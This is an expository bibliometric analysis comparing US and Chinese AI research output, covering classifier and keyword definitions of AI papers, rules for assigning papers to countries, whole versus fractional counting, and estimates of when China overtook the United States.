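Researchers who post a preprint on arXiv choose its subjects from a fixed list, and volunteer moderators check their choices. Dunham and colleagues counted an arXiv paper as AI if it had any of six subjects: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. They used these labels to train SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it belonged to this group. The trained model could then classify papers from any database, provided they had English text.

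On arXiv papers held back from training, the classifier had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%. On the same test, CSET's keywords had a precision of 76% and a recall of 43%, and a version of Elsevier's method, which weights 797 keywords by importance, had 74% and 49%. By 2023 CSET had a newer model and more than twice as many labelled AI papers, and Schoeberl and colleagues reported a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%.

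These scores apply to papers that resemble recent arXiv preprints. The same model classified 81% of the papers from leading AI conferences as AI, and many of those papers had been in its training data. Some of its misses are reasonable, such as a study of the Silk Road online drug market presented at a web conference. ArXiv has few AI papers from before about 2010, which is a more serious limit for a study covering half a century. The first version did worse on papers from the early 2010s, which Dunham and colleagues attribute largely to the shortage of training examples from those years.

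Some tests report only accuracy, the proportion of all decisions that are correct. When AI papers are rare, even a poor classifier can have high accuracy. About 16% of the papers in CSET's 2023 test were about AI, so a program that rejected every paper would have been about 84% accurate. Accuracy can also depend on the source of the labels. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained one classifier on labels written by OpenAI's GPT and another on arXiv's labels. The first was 82% accurate, nine percentage points higher than the second.

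Lu and colleagues combined three methods. SciBERT scores the title and abstract, a second program scores the paper's subject categories, and a keyword search looks for AI terms. A final program uses the three results to decide whether the paper is about AI. On the 4,000 hand-labelled papers, the combined method had 92% precision and 97% recall, while Liu and colleagues' search had 98% precision and 67% recall.

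The ensemble's advantage is probably smaller in practice. Half of the test papers were about AI, a higher proportion than in the 2.49 million papers they were drawn from. The ensemble selected about 1.04 million papers from that larger set, where the same error rates would give it a precision of about 86%. Part of the difference in recall comes from a disagreement about what counts as AI. Lu and colleagues treat "genetic algorithm" (a method that improves solutions by imitating natural selection) as an AI term, while Liu and colleagues rejected it.

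The students who labelled the papers also used a definition of AI that requires some form of statistical learning. A 1985 expert system with hand-written rules would not qualify, so a classifier trained on their labels would be even less suitable for identifying early AI papers than a modern keyword list.

### How far the definitions disagree

Schoeberl and colleagues applied four definitions to the same 72.6 million publications, all from 2010 or later. Three were CSET's keywords, the rebuilt MAG labels and the classifier trained on arXiv. The fourth grouped papers by citation links and counted every paper in a group as AI if most of the group was.

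| Definition | Precision (arXiv) | Recall (arXiv) | Recall (top conferences) | Papers selected | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 50% | 2.49 million | 13% | 44% |
| MAG-style labels | 80% | 64% | 44% | 2.72 million | 13% | 41% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% | 2.71 million | 14% | 38% |
| Citation groups | 89% | 72% | 76% | 1.73 million | 13% | 35% |

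The definitions give similar totals but differ greatly in which papers they select. About 5 million papers met at least one of the four definitions, but only 595,000 met all four. Murdick and colleagues found the same pattern in English-language papers from 2010–2019. Keywords selected 1.08 million papers, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and the SciBERT classifier 1.73 million. Of the papers selected by at least one of these methods, 19% were selected by all three.

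The totals can also differ widely. Liu and colleagues ran four published searches on the same Web of Science journals for 2010 to May 2020. A search for the single phrase "artificial intelligence" found 13,310 articles, their own search found 337,174, and one by the World Intellectual Property Organization found 532,314. The last search includes "logistic regression" and other general statistical terms, so papers from public health and medicine make up much of the difference.

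China's share is 2.7 to 3.4 times the American share under all four of CSET's definitions. The American share barely changes between definitions, while the Chinese share varies by nine percentage points. Language probably explains some of this variation. The keyword search included 35 Chinese terms, and 26% of the papers it selected had a title or abstract in Chinese, compared with 19% for the classifier. Schoeberl and colleagues did not test how accurate the Chinese terms were. They also give precision and recall only for all countries together, so it is unclear which of the four Chinese shares is most accurate.

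The choice of definition matters more for the year in which China's count passes the American one, because the two counts were close around then. That year is 2008 with RAND's keywords, 2011 with Liu and colleagues' search and around 2020 with Okamura's concepts. These studies also used three different databases, so the definition cannot explain the whole difference between the dates.

Estimates of when China overtook the United States in highly cited papers also differ between definitions of AI. Using the SciBERT classifier, Murdick and colleagues found that China overtook the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, had used MAG's AI label and projected that this would happen in 2025. Only 29% of the papers fit both definitions, but the two groups also differed in how they assigned papers to countries and treated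 ties in citation counts.

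## How papers are assigned to countries and counted

Analysts need rules for assigning each AI paper to one or more countries and for dividing credit among them. Most papers are easy to assign because all their authors work in one country. The harder cases include every joint US–China paper, so the rules affect counts of collaboration even more than national totals.

### From an address to a country code

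An affiliation starts as a line of text, such as "Department of Computer Science, Tsinghua University, Beijing 100084, China". The simplest method is to look for a country's name in that line, as *The European Union, China, and the United States* (2014) does. OpenAlex instead matches the line to an institution on its own list and gives the paper that institution's country. According to Okamura, the list has about 109,000 institutions, 94% of which have an identifier in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public register that records each institution's location. The country appears as a two-letter code from the ISO 3166-1 standard, such as US or CN.

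Searching the address text for a country copies any mistake the authors or the publisher made. *A macro level scientometric analysis of world tribology research output (1998-2012)* (2014), a study of research on friction and wear, gives examples of addresses that needed fixing by hand. One in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, ended in "India". Another read only "Toyota Motor Corporation", so the country had to be found through an internet search. Matching addresses to a register of institutions would probably have placed the Milwaukee author correctly, but this method fails when an institution is missing from the register or has a name like another's. There are hundreds of thousands of AI papers, too many to check by hand, so both kinds of error stay in the totals.

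Even a correct address may not show where the work took place. In *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, a brief from the US government's statistics agency for science, Boothby and Schneider (2024) point out that some affiliations are honorary and some authors have moved. A student who finishes a project at Stanford and takes a job in Beijing before the paper appears may list Stanford, the new employer, or both.

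### Authors with posts in both countries

Analysts have three ways to count an author who lists posts in both countries. Under Okamura's rule, each country gets full credit, even if that author wrote the paper alone. The tribology study kept only the main address, so an author with posts in Graz and Vancouver counted for Austria alone. The third way is to split the author's credit. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) gives the example of a paper with five authors, one of whom has addresses in two countries. Each author gets 0.2 of the credit, so that author adds 0.1 to each country.

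Multiple affiliations have become more common. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, studied 22 million journal articles in Scopus and found that the share of authors with more than one affiliation rose from about 10% in 1996 to 16% in 2019. About a quarter of these multiple affiliations spanned more than one country, most often involving the United States, China, Germany or the United Kingdom. Tong and Yang (2023), in *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences*, looked only at first and corresponding authors, who usually lead the work. They found that 6% of papers in Web of Science in 2021 had a first or corresponding author with addresses in two or more countries. Both studies cover all fields, so the figures for AI may differ.

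Rankings give institutions a reason to seek researchers who will list them as a second affiliation. Hottenrott and colleagues imagine a university with four researchers, a college with three and an institute with two, each of whom publishes one article. If two of the university's researchers also list the institute, the institute's total rises from two articles to four, passing the college's three, without any extra research. They cite a study of highly cited authors in which Saudi Arabia ranked high only when secondary affiliations were counted.

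For the United States and China, the main difficulty is that fewer authors list two addresses than before. Tong and Yang found that the proportion of Chinese papers led by authors with posts in more than one country fell after 2018. A 2022 analysis for *Nature*, reported by the South China Morning Post, found that the number of authors declaring both US and Chinese affiliations had dropped by more than 20% in three years. When such an author stops listing one affiliation, a paper can stop being counted as joint even though the work continues as before. Some of any recent fall in joint papers may therefore come from changes in the affiliations authors list.

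### Hong Kong, company laboratories and nationality

ISO 3166-1 gives Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan their own codes. Figures for "China" based on the code CN therefore cover only the mainland, as Hung (2025) states in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. Okamura, like Hung, took country data from OpenAlex, so Okamura's figures for China presumably cover only the mainland too. Under this coding, a paper by Stanford and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is not a US–China joint paper, and one by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong university counts as international collaboration for China.

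Adding Hong Kong's whole count to the mainland's would count papers with addresses in both places twice. An analyst who wants to include Hong Kong has to go back to the papers and count once each paper with an address in either place. Fractional counts can be added directly.

Okamura's rule assigns a company's papers to the country where the listed institution is located. Papers from the research laboratory that Microsoft has had in Beijing since 1998 therefore count as Chinese, even though an American company pays for them, and papers from the laboratory that the Chinese company Baidu opened in Silicon Valley count as American. A paper by Microsoft researchers in Redmond and Beijing counts as a joint paper, even though only one company is involved. The Beijing laboratory's papers are counted correctly under this rule only if the database has a separate entry for it. If the software matches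 "Microsoft Research" to the head office in Redmond, they count as American.

These rules don't depend on nationality, so the American total includes many papers with a Chinese-born author. In *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, Xie and Freeman (2023) estimated the share of US-addressed papers with an author born in mainland China. Papers don't state where authors were born, so they inferred it from names. An author called Jianguo Xie counted as mainland-born because both names follow the mainland's spelling system, while John Xie did not. By this test, 26.9% of US-addressed papers in 2018 had at least one mainland-born author. The method misses people who have taken an English first name, and the figure covers 21 fields of science and engineering combined.

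### Three ways to credit a joint paper

Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 different ways of dividing credit for a paper. Comparisons of the United States and China mostly use one of three. Suppose a paper has *n* authors from *k* countries, and *m* of the authors are in the country of interest. If *m* is zero, the country gets nothing under any rule. Otherwise it gets:

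- whole counting: 1
- fractional counting by author: *m* / *n*
- fractional counting by country: 1 / *k*

A country's total is the sum of its credits over all papers. The term "full counting" can be confusing because Waltman and van Eck use it to mean whole counting, while Okamura uses it for a rule that gives a country one credit for every author.

In a set of ten invented papers, four have only American authors, three have only Chinese authors, two each have one American and three Chinese authors, and one has one American and one British author. Under whole counting, the United States gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 credits and China gets 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing each paper's credit equally among its authors gives the United States 4 + (2 × 1/4) + 1/2 = 5.0 and China 3 + (2 × 3/4) = 4.5. Dividing it equally among countries gives the United States 4 + (2 × 1/2) + 1/2 = 5.5 and China 3 + (2 × 1/2) = 4.0.

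| Rule | US credits | Chinese credits | All credits | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, as a share of papers | 7 | 5 | 13 | 70% | 50% |
| Whole, as a share of credits | 7 | 5 | 13 | 54% | 38% |
| Fractional by author | 5.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 50% | 45% |
| Fractional by country | 5.5 | 4.0 | 10 | 55% | 40% |

The first two rows use the same counts but different denominators. Dividing by the ten papers gives the proportion of papers in which a country took part, and the shares of all countries add up to 130%. Dividing by the 13 credits makes the shares add up to 100%, but each country's share then depends on other countries' participation. If a Canadian joined the American and British authors, there would be 14 credits. The American share would fall to 50% and the Chinese share to 36%, although both countries took part in the same papers as before. Fractional counting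 avoids this problem because the credits always add up to the number of papers.

Changing the denominator changes each country's percentage but not the ratio between them. The US share is 1.4 times China's in both whole-counting rows, 1.1 times when counted by author, and nearly 1.4 times when counted by country. Ratios are therefore safer than percentages for comparing studies that use different denominators.

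When the totals are close, an author's second address can matter more than either choice. Suppose one of the four all-American papers has a single author, who also takes a post in Beijing and lists it second. Under whole counting, the United States stays at 7, China rises to 6, and the number of joint papers rises from two to three. Fractional counting by author moves half a credit from the United States to China, which puts China ahead by 5.0 to 4.5. If the analyst keeps only the first address, nothing changes.

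### The case for each method

Okamura chose whole counting to measure each country's presence in research. Okamura gives the example of a paper with 100 authors, ten from each of ten countries. Giving a credit for every author would give each country 10 for a single result, which Okamura considers too much. Dividing one credit among the authors would give each country 0.1, making its presence look negligible. Whole counting gives each country 1. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) makes a similar case, treating whole counts as a sign of participation and access to knowledge.

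Whole counting is also less affected by incomplete records, an important advantage in OpenAlex. If the database is missing the institutions of two of the three Chinese authors on a joint paper, each country still gets one credit. Fractional counting by author would give China too little credit, by an amount that depends on whether the analyst leaves out the missing credit or spreads it over the remaining authors.

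Whole counting does not account for how much each country contributed. A paper with one Chinese author and a hundred American ones counts as much for China as a paper written entirely in Beijing. The method also favours countries that collaborate a lot, because a joint paper by two countries produces two credits and a paper by one country produces only one. American AI researchers collaborate abroad much more often than Chinese ones, so whole counting inflates the American total.

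*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that most studies comparing whole and fractional counting favor fractional counting, often because whole counts add up to more than the number of papers. Waltman and van Eck call it "absolutely essential" for comparing countries, mainly because of how whole counting affects citation averages. International papers are cited more on average, and whole counting includes them several times, which inflates the averages of countries that write many of them. For counts of papers alone, the argument for fractional counting is that each paper should count once.

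*Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) objects that splitting credit equally between countries ignores how much each contributed. Counting by author partly solves this problem, but it gives the person who designed the study the same credit as the person who ran one test. Waltman and van Eck argue that such errors should cancel out over a large set of papers, because a country will contribute more than it is credited for on some papers and less on others.

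That reply is reasonable for a country's whole output but weaker for US–China papers, because errors cancel only if they go in both directions. If American partners tended to contribute a senior researcher and Chinese partners a larger team of students, counting by author would consistently shift credit to China. Team size has a similar effect. A joint paper with one author from each country gives the United States 0.5, and adding two more Chinese authors cuts that to 0.25, even if the American did the same work. The extra authors would not change a count by country.

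The kind of fractional counting used makes little difference to national totals. Waltman and van Eck compared several kinds for 25 countries, using Web of Science papers in all fields from 2009 and 2010. Counting by author, by address and by institution gave results within 1.5% of one another for every country. But switching from whole counting to fractional counting by address lowered the American total by 16%, the Chinese total by 12% and the Swiss total by 42%.

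### Why the choice matters more as collaboration grows

The three rules give different totals only because some papers have authors in more than one country. Let *r* be a country's international collaboration rate and *s* the average share of credit for those papers that goes to foreign partners. The country's fractional total is then its whole-count total multiplied by (1 − *r* × *s*). If half the credit goes abroad, fractional counting lowers the total by 2.5% at a collaboration rate of 5%, and by 20% at a rate of 40%. The choice of rule hardly mattered in the 1970s, when American and Chinese researchers wrote almost nothing together, but it can now affect which country ranks first.

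The effect of fractional counting on the ranking depends on the difference between the two countries' rates of international co-authorship. Boothby and Schneider found that 24% of American AI articles in Scopus had a foreign partner in 2003 and 39% in 2022. China's rate was 7% in 2009, reached 23% in 2015 and fell to 16% in 2022. If half the credit for these articles goes abroad, fractional counting reduces the American total for 2022 by about 20% but the Chinese total by only 8%. That raises China's total relative to the American one by about 14%.

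*India's rank and global share in scientific research* (Singh, Arora and colleagues, 2020) shows that the counting rule can change whether the United States or China ranks first. It uses US National Science Foundation figures for all fields, drawn from Scopus. In the same 2016 data, the United States led under whole counting, with 541,080 papers to China's 483,862, while China led under fractional counting, with about 438,300 papers to about 427,300 for the United States.

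In the Nature Index, which covers research articles in selected natural-science journals, the choice between whole and fractional counting has had a growing effect on the comparison between China and the United States. The index's "Count" is a whole count, and its "Share" divides each article according to the proportion of authors in each place. Nature (2023) reports that China's Share was 72% of its Count in 2015 and 82% in 2022, while the American figure fell from 75% to 70%. Fractional counting therefore slightly favoured the United States in 2015, but in 2022 it raised the ratio of China's total to the American total by 17%.

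China overtook the United States in the index in 2022, with a Share of 19,373 to 17,610. Dividing those figures by the percentages gives whole counts of roughly 23,600 for China and 25,200 for the United States. China's widely reported lead therefore depended on fractional counting, and the United States was still ahead under whole counting.

### Two counts for 2025

Two recent figures for AI differ by more than this. *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, a chart on Dror Poleg's data website, uses whole counting and shows China on roughly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025. Hung's fractional count, part of a series that starts in 2000, gives China 35.91% and the United States 12.01%, so China's share is about three times the US share. Both use OpenAlex, but they differ in several ways besides the counting method.

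| | Poleg | Hung |
|---|---|---|
| China compared with the US | About 2 times | 3.0 times |
| Counting rule | Whole | Fractional by author |
| Types of work | Articles only | Journal, conference and workshop papers |
| Definition of AI | Primary topic falls in OpenAlex's AI subfield | Labelled "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" |
| Date of the data | After the end of 2025 | Late 2025, so the year is incomplete |

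The AI collaboration rates for 2022 imply that fractional counting raises the ratio of Chinese to American papers by about 14%, while Singh and colleagues' totals imply 15% and the Nature Index implies 17%. An increase of about 15% would take Poleg's ratio from 2.0 to 2.3, closing roughly a third of the gap with Hung's. Poleg's "roughly twice" could mean anything from about 1.8 to 2.2, so the share of the gap closed may be between a fifth and two-fifths.

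The choice of counting method is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. To do so, fractional counting would have to raise the ratio of Chinese to American AI papers by half. If 16% of Chinese papers have a foreign partner and half the credit for each joint paper goes abroad, about 77% of American papers would also need a foreign partner, twice the rate that Boothby and Schneider found.

The rest must come from the other differences, of which the definition of AI is probably the most important. Poleg excludes papers mainly about computer vision, one of China's strengths. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which supplied Hung's data, includes vision papers if they also have one of its two labels, according to its methodological note on *OpenAlex*. In Poleg's companion chart, *U.S. vs. China AI Research by Topic*, China is ahead in most large applied topics and the United States is stronger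 in some areas at the frontier. A definition that includes more applications should therefore raise China's ratio.

Whole counting can also produce a ratio above three with a different database and definition. Boothby and Schneider's whole count of AI articles in Scopus for 2022 has 42,524 from China and 12,642 from the United States, a ratio of 3.4. The download date may also matter, because Hung downloaded the data before OpenAlex had all of the year's papers. If OpenAlex added Chinese papers sooner than American ones, the early figures would exaggerate China's lead.

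The OECD publishes both a raw count and a fractional count of the same papers. Comparing the two for 2025 would show the effect of the counting method alone, because the database, definition and date are the same.

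## The two countries' shares from 1971 to 2020

By Okamura's counts, the United States accounted for about 60% of AI papers from the ten countries that published the most in 1971–1990, and a little over a quarter in 2011–2020. China was outside the top ten in the first period and roughly level with the United States in the last. American output grew throughout, but China's grew much faster.

### Okamura's four periods

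Okamura draws each period as a ring, with an arc for each of the top ten countries and marks showing its number of papers. The national totals below are read from those marks, so they are given as ranges. Each share is the midpoint of a country's range divided by the combined total for the ten countries, and could be off by up to ten percentage points. The shares are higher than shares of world output because the ring leaves out countries below tenth place. The last two columns come from Okamura's *Atlas*, which charts the 50 institutions with the most AI papers in each period.

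| Period | US papers | Chinese papers | US share of the ten | Chinese share of the ten | US institutions in top 50 | Chinese institutions in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1990 | 200,000–210,000 | Under 10,000 | About 60% | Not in the ten | 39 | 0 |
| 1991–2000 | 280,000–300,000 | 20,000–40,000 | About 47% | About 5% | 34 | 0 |
| 2001–2010 | 540,000–600,000 | 480,000–540,000 | About 33% | About 29% | 19 | 16 |
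| 2011–2020 | 800,000–1 million | 800,000–1 million | About 27% | About 27% | 16 | 19 |

The American total for 1971–1990 averages about 10,000 papers a year, which looks high for a field that a few laboratories dominated at the start of the period. Okamura's broad definition probably includes a good deal of neighbouring work in engineering and statistics. Three of the 39 American institutions in the top 50 were NASA centres, including Langley, which worked mainly on aeronautics. The other 11 institutions were in Canada, Britain and Japan. China was already among the 30 largest producers, but it had fewer than 10,000 papers over the twenty years, because it ranked below the Netherlands, which was tenth and also had fewer than 10,000.

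In the 1990s China entered the top ten countries in seventh place, behind the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany, Canada and France. No Chinese institution reached the top 50, so the country's papers must have come from many institutions with modest totals. The University of California, Berkeley, ranked first among institutions with 4,734 papers, followed by Stanford, Michigan, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The University of Toronto was the only institution outside the United States in the top ten.

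China advanced most between 2001 and 2010, when it published at least 12 times as many papers as in the 1990s, while American output roughly doubled. Tsinghua University published the most papers of any institution, with 16,391, followed by Harbin Institute of Technology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Zhejiang University. Stanford, the highest-ranked American institution, was fifth with 11,390. Two of the 16 Chinese institutions are universities in Hong Kong, which the *Atlas* lists under China's country code, so Okamura's national totals may include Hong Kong.

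The national totals for 2011–2020 are too close to rank from the chart. The Chinese Academy of Sciences came first among institutions with 36,084 papers, but it is a national network of institutes, so it is not directly comparable with a university. Tsinghua was second with 29,571, and Stanford was sixth with 20,870. American universities fell in the rankings even though they published more. Berkeley's total rose from 4,734 in the 1990s to 9,898 in the 2000s and 16,366 in the 2010s, while its rank fell from first to ninth to seventeenth.

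### Growth rates in Scopus

Ten-year totals do not show how fast either country was growing from year to year. Ish and colleagues at RAND estimated this from their keyword counts in Scopus, which run from 1962 to 2018 for the United States and from 1981 to 2018 for China. They fitted a log-linear model to each country's yearly total *n*:

ln *n* = *m* × year + *b*

If output grows by the same percentage every year, its natural logarithm follows a straight line with slope *m*. The annual growth rate is e^*m* − 1, and output doubles every ln 2 / *m* years. The fit for China allows the slope to change at the point where its total first matched the US total, between 2008 and 2009. The slope fell from 0.294 before that point to 0.073 after it.

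| Country and period | Slope | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1962–2018 | 0.105 | 11.0% | 6.6 years |
| China, 1981 to parity | 0.294 | 34.1% | 2.4 years |
| China, parity to 2018 | 0.073 | 7.5% | 9.6 years |

At these rates, Chinese output grew about 2,800-fold between 1981 and 2008, and American output grew 17-fold. The Chinese figure is so large partly because the series starts from a handful of papers.

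Ish and colleagues conclude that China's growth slowed to about the American rate once it caught up. They suggest that a common limit, such as the number of journals willing to publish AI papers, might have held both countries back. The evidence that the slowdown is linked to parity is weak, however, because they chose where to put the bend and did not test whether 2006 or 2011 would fit better. Other Scopus data also show a temporary surge in Chinese papers around 2008, which would make the line steeper before the bend and flatter after it.

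The fitted rates also don't quite match the conclusion that the two countries now grow at a similar pace. If China grew 7.5% a year and the United States 11%, China would be about a quarter behind again by 2018. Yet *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) found China well ahead in Scopus in 2017, with 25% of AI papers to the American 17%. The stray "logistic regression" papers in RAND's counts may explain part of the contradiction, because American researchers publish a great deal in medicine and the social sciences.

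Ish and colleagues also measured how many years China was behind on each topic. In 1987, for example, 75 American papers matched "neural network". China first reached that number in 1993, when it had 220, so its lag was six years. The average lag across all topics shrank by about 0.6 years per year and reached zero in mid-2011, three years after China's total had caught up. Ish and colleagues attribute this three-year gap to China's concentration on neural networks, which raised its total while it was still behind on many other subjects.

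### World shares since 2000

Hung's fractional shares from OpenAlex cover every country, so they are closer to true shares of world output than the readings from Okamura's rings. The European figures include the 27 current EU members in every year and exclude Britain.

| Year | United States | China | EU | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27.6% | 4.9% | 29.5% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| 2005 | 22.9% | 18.3% | 22.3% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
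| 2010 | 14.9% | 28.7% | 23.0% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| 2015 | 15.6% | 17.0% | 23.2% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| 2020 | 18.5% | 20.6% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 12.0% | 35.9% | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.1% |

The US share of AI research papers fell by about nine percentage points between 2000 and 2020. The EU's share fell by 12 points and Japan's by five, while China's rose by 16 and India's by seven. Comparing only the United States and China leaves out much of this change. India's gain also affected the American share, and the EU as a bloc had a larger share than either country in 2015.

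China's large lead is recent. In 2020, the last year Okamura covers, China was only two percentage points ahead of the United States. By 2025 the gap had grown to 24 points, although Hung treats the 2025 figures as provisional. Most of the increase came quickly, as China's share rose from 20.6% in 2020 to 29.2% in 2022.

The AI Index (2021) shows a larger Chinese lead for 2020 than Hung does. It used MAG and counted journal papers separately, with China at 18.0%, the United States at 12.3% and the EU at 8.6%. China's share was therefore nearly 1.5 times the US share, compared with 1.1 times in Hung's series. The United States does better when both journal and conference papers are counted, because China did not pass it in conference papers until 2019.

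Both journal percentages are probably too low because of the total used to calculate them. The same edition reports that East Asia, Europe and North America together had 54% of AI journal papers in 2020. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), also using MAG data, reports 83% for the same three regions in 2018. So large a drop in two years is implausible. More likely, the later edition kept papers of unknown origin in the total, which would lower every country's share without changing the ratio between China and the United States.

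### When China overtook the United States

Published dates for when China's share of AI papers passed the US share range from 2004 to about 2020. The highlights of the 2019 AI Index give one of the earlier dates, 2006, for journal and conference papers in Scopus.

| Date | Source | Database | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 briefly, then 2017 | AI Index, 2021 edition | MAG | Journal papers |
| 2005–2006 | Hung | OpenAlex | All types, fractional counting |
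| 2006 | AI Index, 2019 edition | Scopus | Journal and conference papers |
| 2008 | Ish and colleagues | Scopus | Keyword matches |
| 2011 | Liu and colleagues | Web of Science | Keyword matches |
| 2019 | AI Index, 2021 edition | MAG | Conference papers |
| About 2020 | Okamura | OpenAlex | All types, whole counting |

Differences in databases, field definitions and counting rules can explain the spread among the earlier dates. At RAND's fitted rates, the ratio of Chinese to American papers rose by about 21% a year before parity. A change of method that raised this ratio by 15%, roughly the effect of fractional counting in recent data, would make the crossover only nine months earlier, and doubling the ratio would make it less than four years earlier. The dates from 2004 to 2011 are therefore about as close as one would expect from such different methods.

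The date of a later crossover depends much more on the method, because the two countries' output was growing at similar rates. In the AI Index's Scopus data, China published 3.5 times as many AI papers in 2019 as in 2014, and the United States 2.75 times as many. The ratio of Chinese to US papers rose by only about 5% a year, so changing that ratio by 15% would move the crossover by about three years.

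The lead also switched between the countries more than once in some series. China led in MAG's journal papers in 2004, lost the lead and regained it in 2017. In Hung's series, China was ahead from 2006 to 2016, and the two countries were then almost level for about a year before China pulled away.

Okamura's series probably contains an earlier crossover too. Okamura writes that China surpassed the United States around 2020, but the period totals are hard to reconcile with a single crossing. China had at most 40,000 papers in the 1990s, so it must have started the next decade far behind, yet its total for that decade was almost as high as the American total. If American output rose steadily from 40,000 papers in 2001 to about 75,000 by the end of the decade, Chinese output would have had to rise from about 6,000 to 96,000 to reach its total. It would have passed American output in about 2007.

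If so, Okamura's date does not contradict Hung's, even though they are 14 years apart, because Hung's is the first time China took the lead in OpenAlex and Okamura's is the most recent. The first date is the crossover year in the strict sense, but China's present lead began at the most recent one.

### China's decline after 2009

China lost its early lead in OpenAlex because its measured share of AI papers fell. Hung's yearly figures for China peak in 2009 and decline until 2016. Okamura found that China's number of papers in many fields also dropped sharply from about 2011 to 2016. A fall this large would be a major event in the history of Chinese science if it were real.

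Scopus shows no such fall for Chinese research as a whole, but it does show a shorter, earlier fall for AI. Shoham and colleagues describe a "spike and drop" in Chinese AI papers around 2008. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, which used different data, also found a spike around 2009. The decline in AI papers in OpenAlex therefore seems to combine the end of a surge soon after 2009 with a separate, longer fall that followed.

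Conferences are the best explanation for the surge. Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a digest for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, describes China's Scopus figure for 2008–2012 as "somewhat inflated due to a glut of conferences". Elsevier runs Scopus, so it should know what it added in those years, but it gives no number for the extra papers. Shoham and colleagues speculate that a government science programme for 2006–2020 caused the increase. The programme could explain why output rose, but not why it fell again more than ten years before the programme ended.

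The longer fall comes mainly from the loss of Chinese-language papers, which Zheng and colleagues traced to the CNKI database. They did not look at AI separately, but Hung's shares can be used for a rough check.

If CNKI supplied 60% of China's AI papers in 2010, about the same proportion as across all fields, removing them would lower China's share that year from 28.7% to 13.8%. The American share would rise from 14.9% to 18.0% because the world total would be smaller. China's share would then have risen to 17.0% in 2015 and 20.6% in 2020, without the decline after 2010. If CNKI supplied only 30% of the AI papers, China's 2010 share would still have been about 22%, and part of the decline would remain. The decline disappears if CNKI supplied about half or more.

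China's high share in 2010 at least partly reflects real research, but it is not comparable with its share in 2015, when OpenAlex no longer included most of the Chinese-language literature. The early crossover in Hung's series has the same problem. China was ahead of the US in 2010 if Chinese-language papers are counted, but behind without them under the 60% assumption.

Hung also tested for the year in which each country's trend changed most, and found 2012 for China and 2006 for the United States. Hung notes that 2012 coincides with a breakthrough in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and with heavier Chinese investment, but adds that the test cannot identify a cause. 2012 was also the first year after the supply of CNKI papers began to collapse, which fits the decline that followed much better than a breakthrough or new investment.

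Okamura's explanation is a fall in the number of researchers. Okamura cites figures from both the OECD and UNESCO. In UNESCO's figures, China fell from 1,176 researchers per million people in 2008 to 847 in 2009. Both series fall by 28%, which suggests that they come from the same Chinese statistics and are not independent evidence of the fall.

The fall coincides with the change of definition in 2009, when China stopped reporting "scientists and engineers" and adopted the narrower category in the OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to research statistics. China's total research and development staff, including technicians and support staff, rose that year. The number of researchers under the new definition then grew through the years when OpenAlex shows fewer papers.

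### A smaller share of a larger total

A country's share falls whenever its output grows more slowly than the world's. The AI Index found that the world published nearly 12 times as many peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019 as in 2000. At RAND's fitted rate of 11% a year, American output would have grown about 7.3 times over the same period. The American share would then have fallen by almost 40%, even though American output grew every year. The AI Index and RAND define AI differently, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect.

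American output also rose in direct counts. Quartz's *Europe publishes more AI papers than the US or China* reported that output grew 13% in the United States in 2017, 17% in China and 8% in Europe. In Okamura's totals, the American average rose from about 10,000 papers a year in 1971–1990 to between 80,000 and 100,000 in 2011–2020.

The American share also fell unevenly. In Hung's series, it dropped by almost half between 2000 and 2010, then recovered from 14.9% to 18.5% by 2020. Part of that recovery occurred because Chinese-language papers disappeared from the total. Under the 60% assumption, the American share barely rose, from 18.0% in 2010 to 18.5% in 2020.

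Hung suggests that the long-term American decline may be partly due to researchers moving from universities to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. But many company researchers still publish, and Shoham and colleagues found 1.7 times as many corporate AI papers from the United States in 2017 as in 2009. The move to industry may have slowed the growth of American output, but these figures don't show by how much.

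### Why China's output grew

The usual explanations for China's growth are more money, more doctoral students, rewards for publishing and national plans for AI. These overlap in time, so their effects are hard to separate. They also don't explain the earliest growth well, because Chinese output was already rising fast in the 1980s and 1990s, when universities were recovering from the Cultural Revolution and a few dozen extra papers could double the yearly total.

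Funding probably mattered most after 2000. China's spending on research and development rose from about 0.9% of its gross domestic product in 2000 to about 2.4% in 2020, while the economy grew several times over. The government's plan for 2006–2020 made increasing this spending a national goal. Shoham and colleagues found that AI papers from Chinese government institutions rose by 400% between 2007 and 2017, while those from Chinese companies rose by 73%.

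However, government laboratories were not the main source of the growth. About 92% of China's AI papers in 2017 had an author at a university or other academic institution. Public money may still have paid for much of this research, since an affiliation shows only where an author works.

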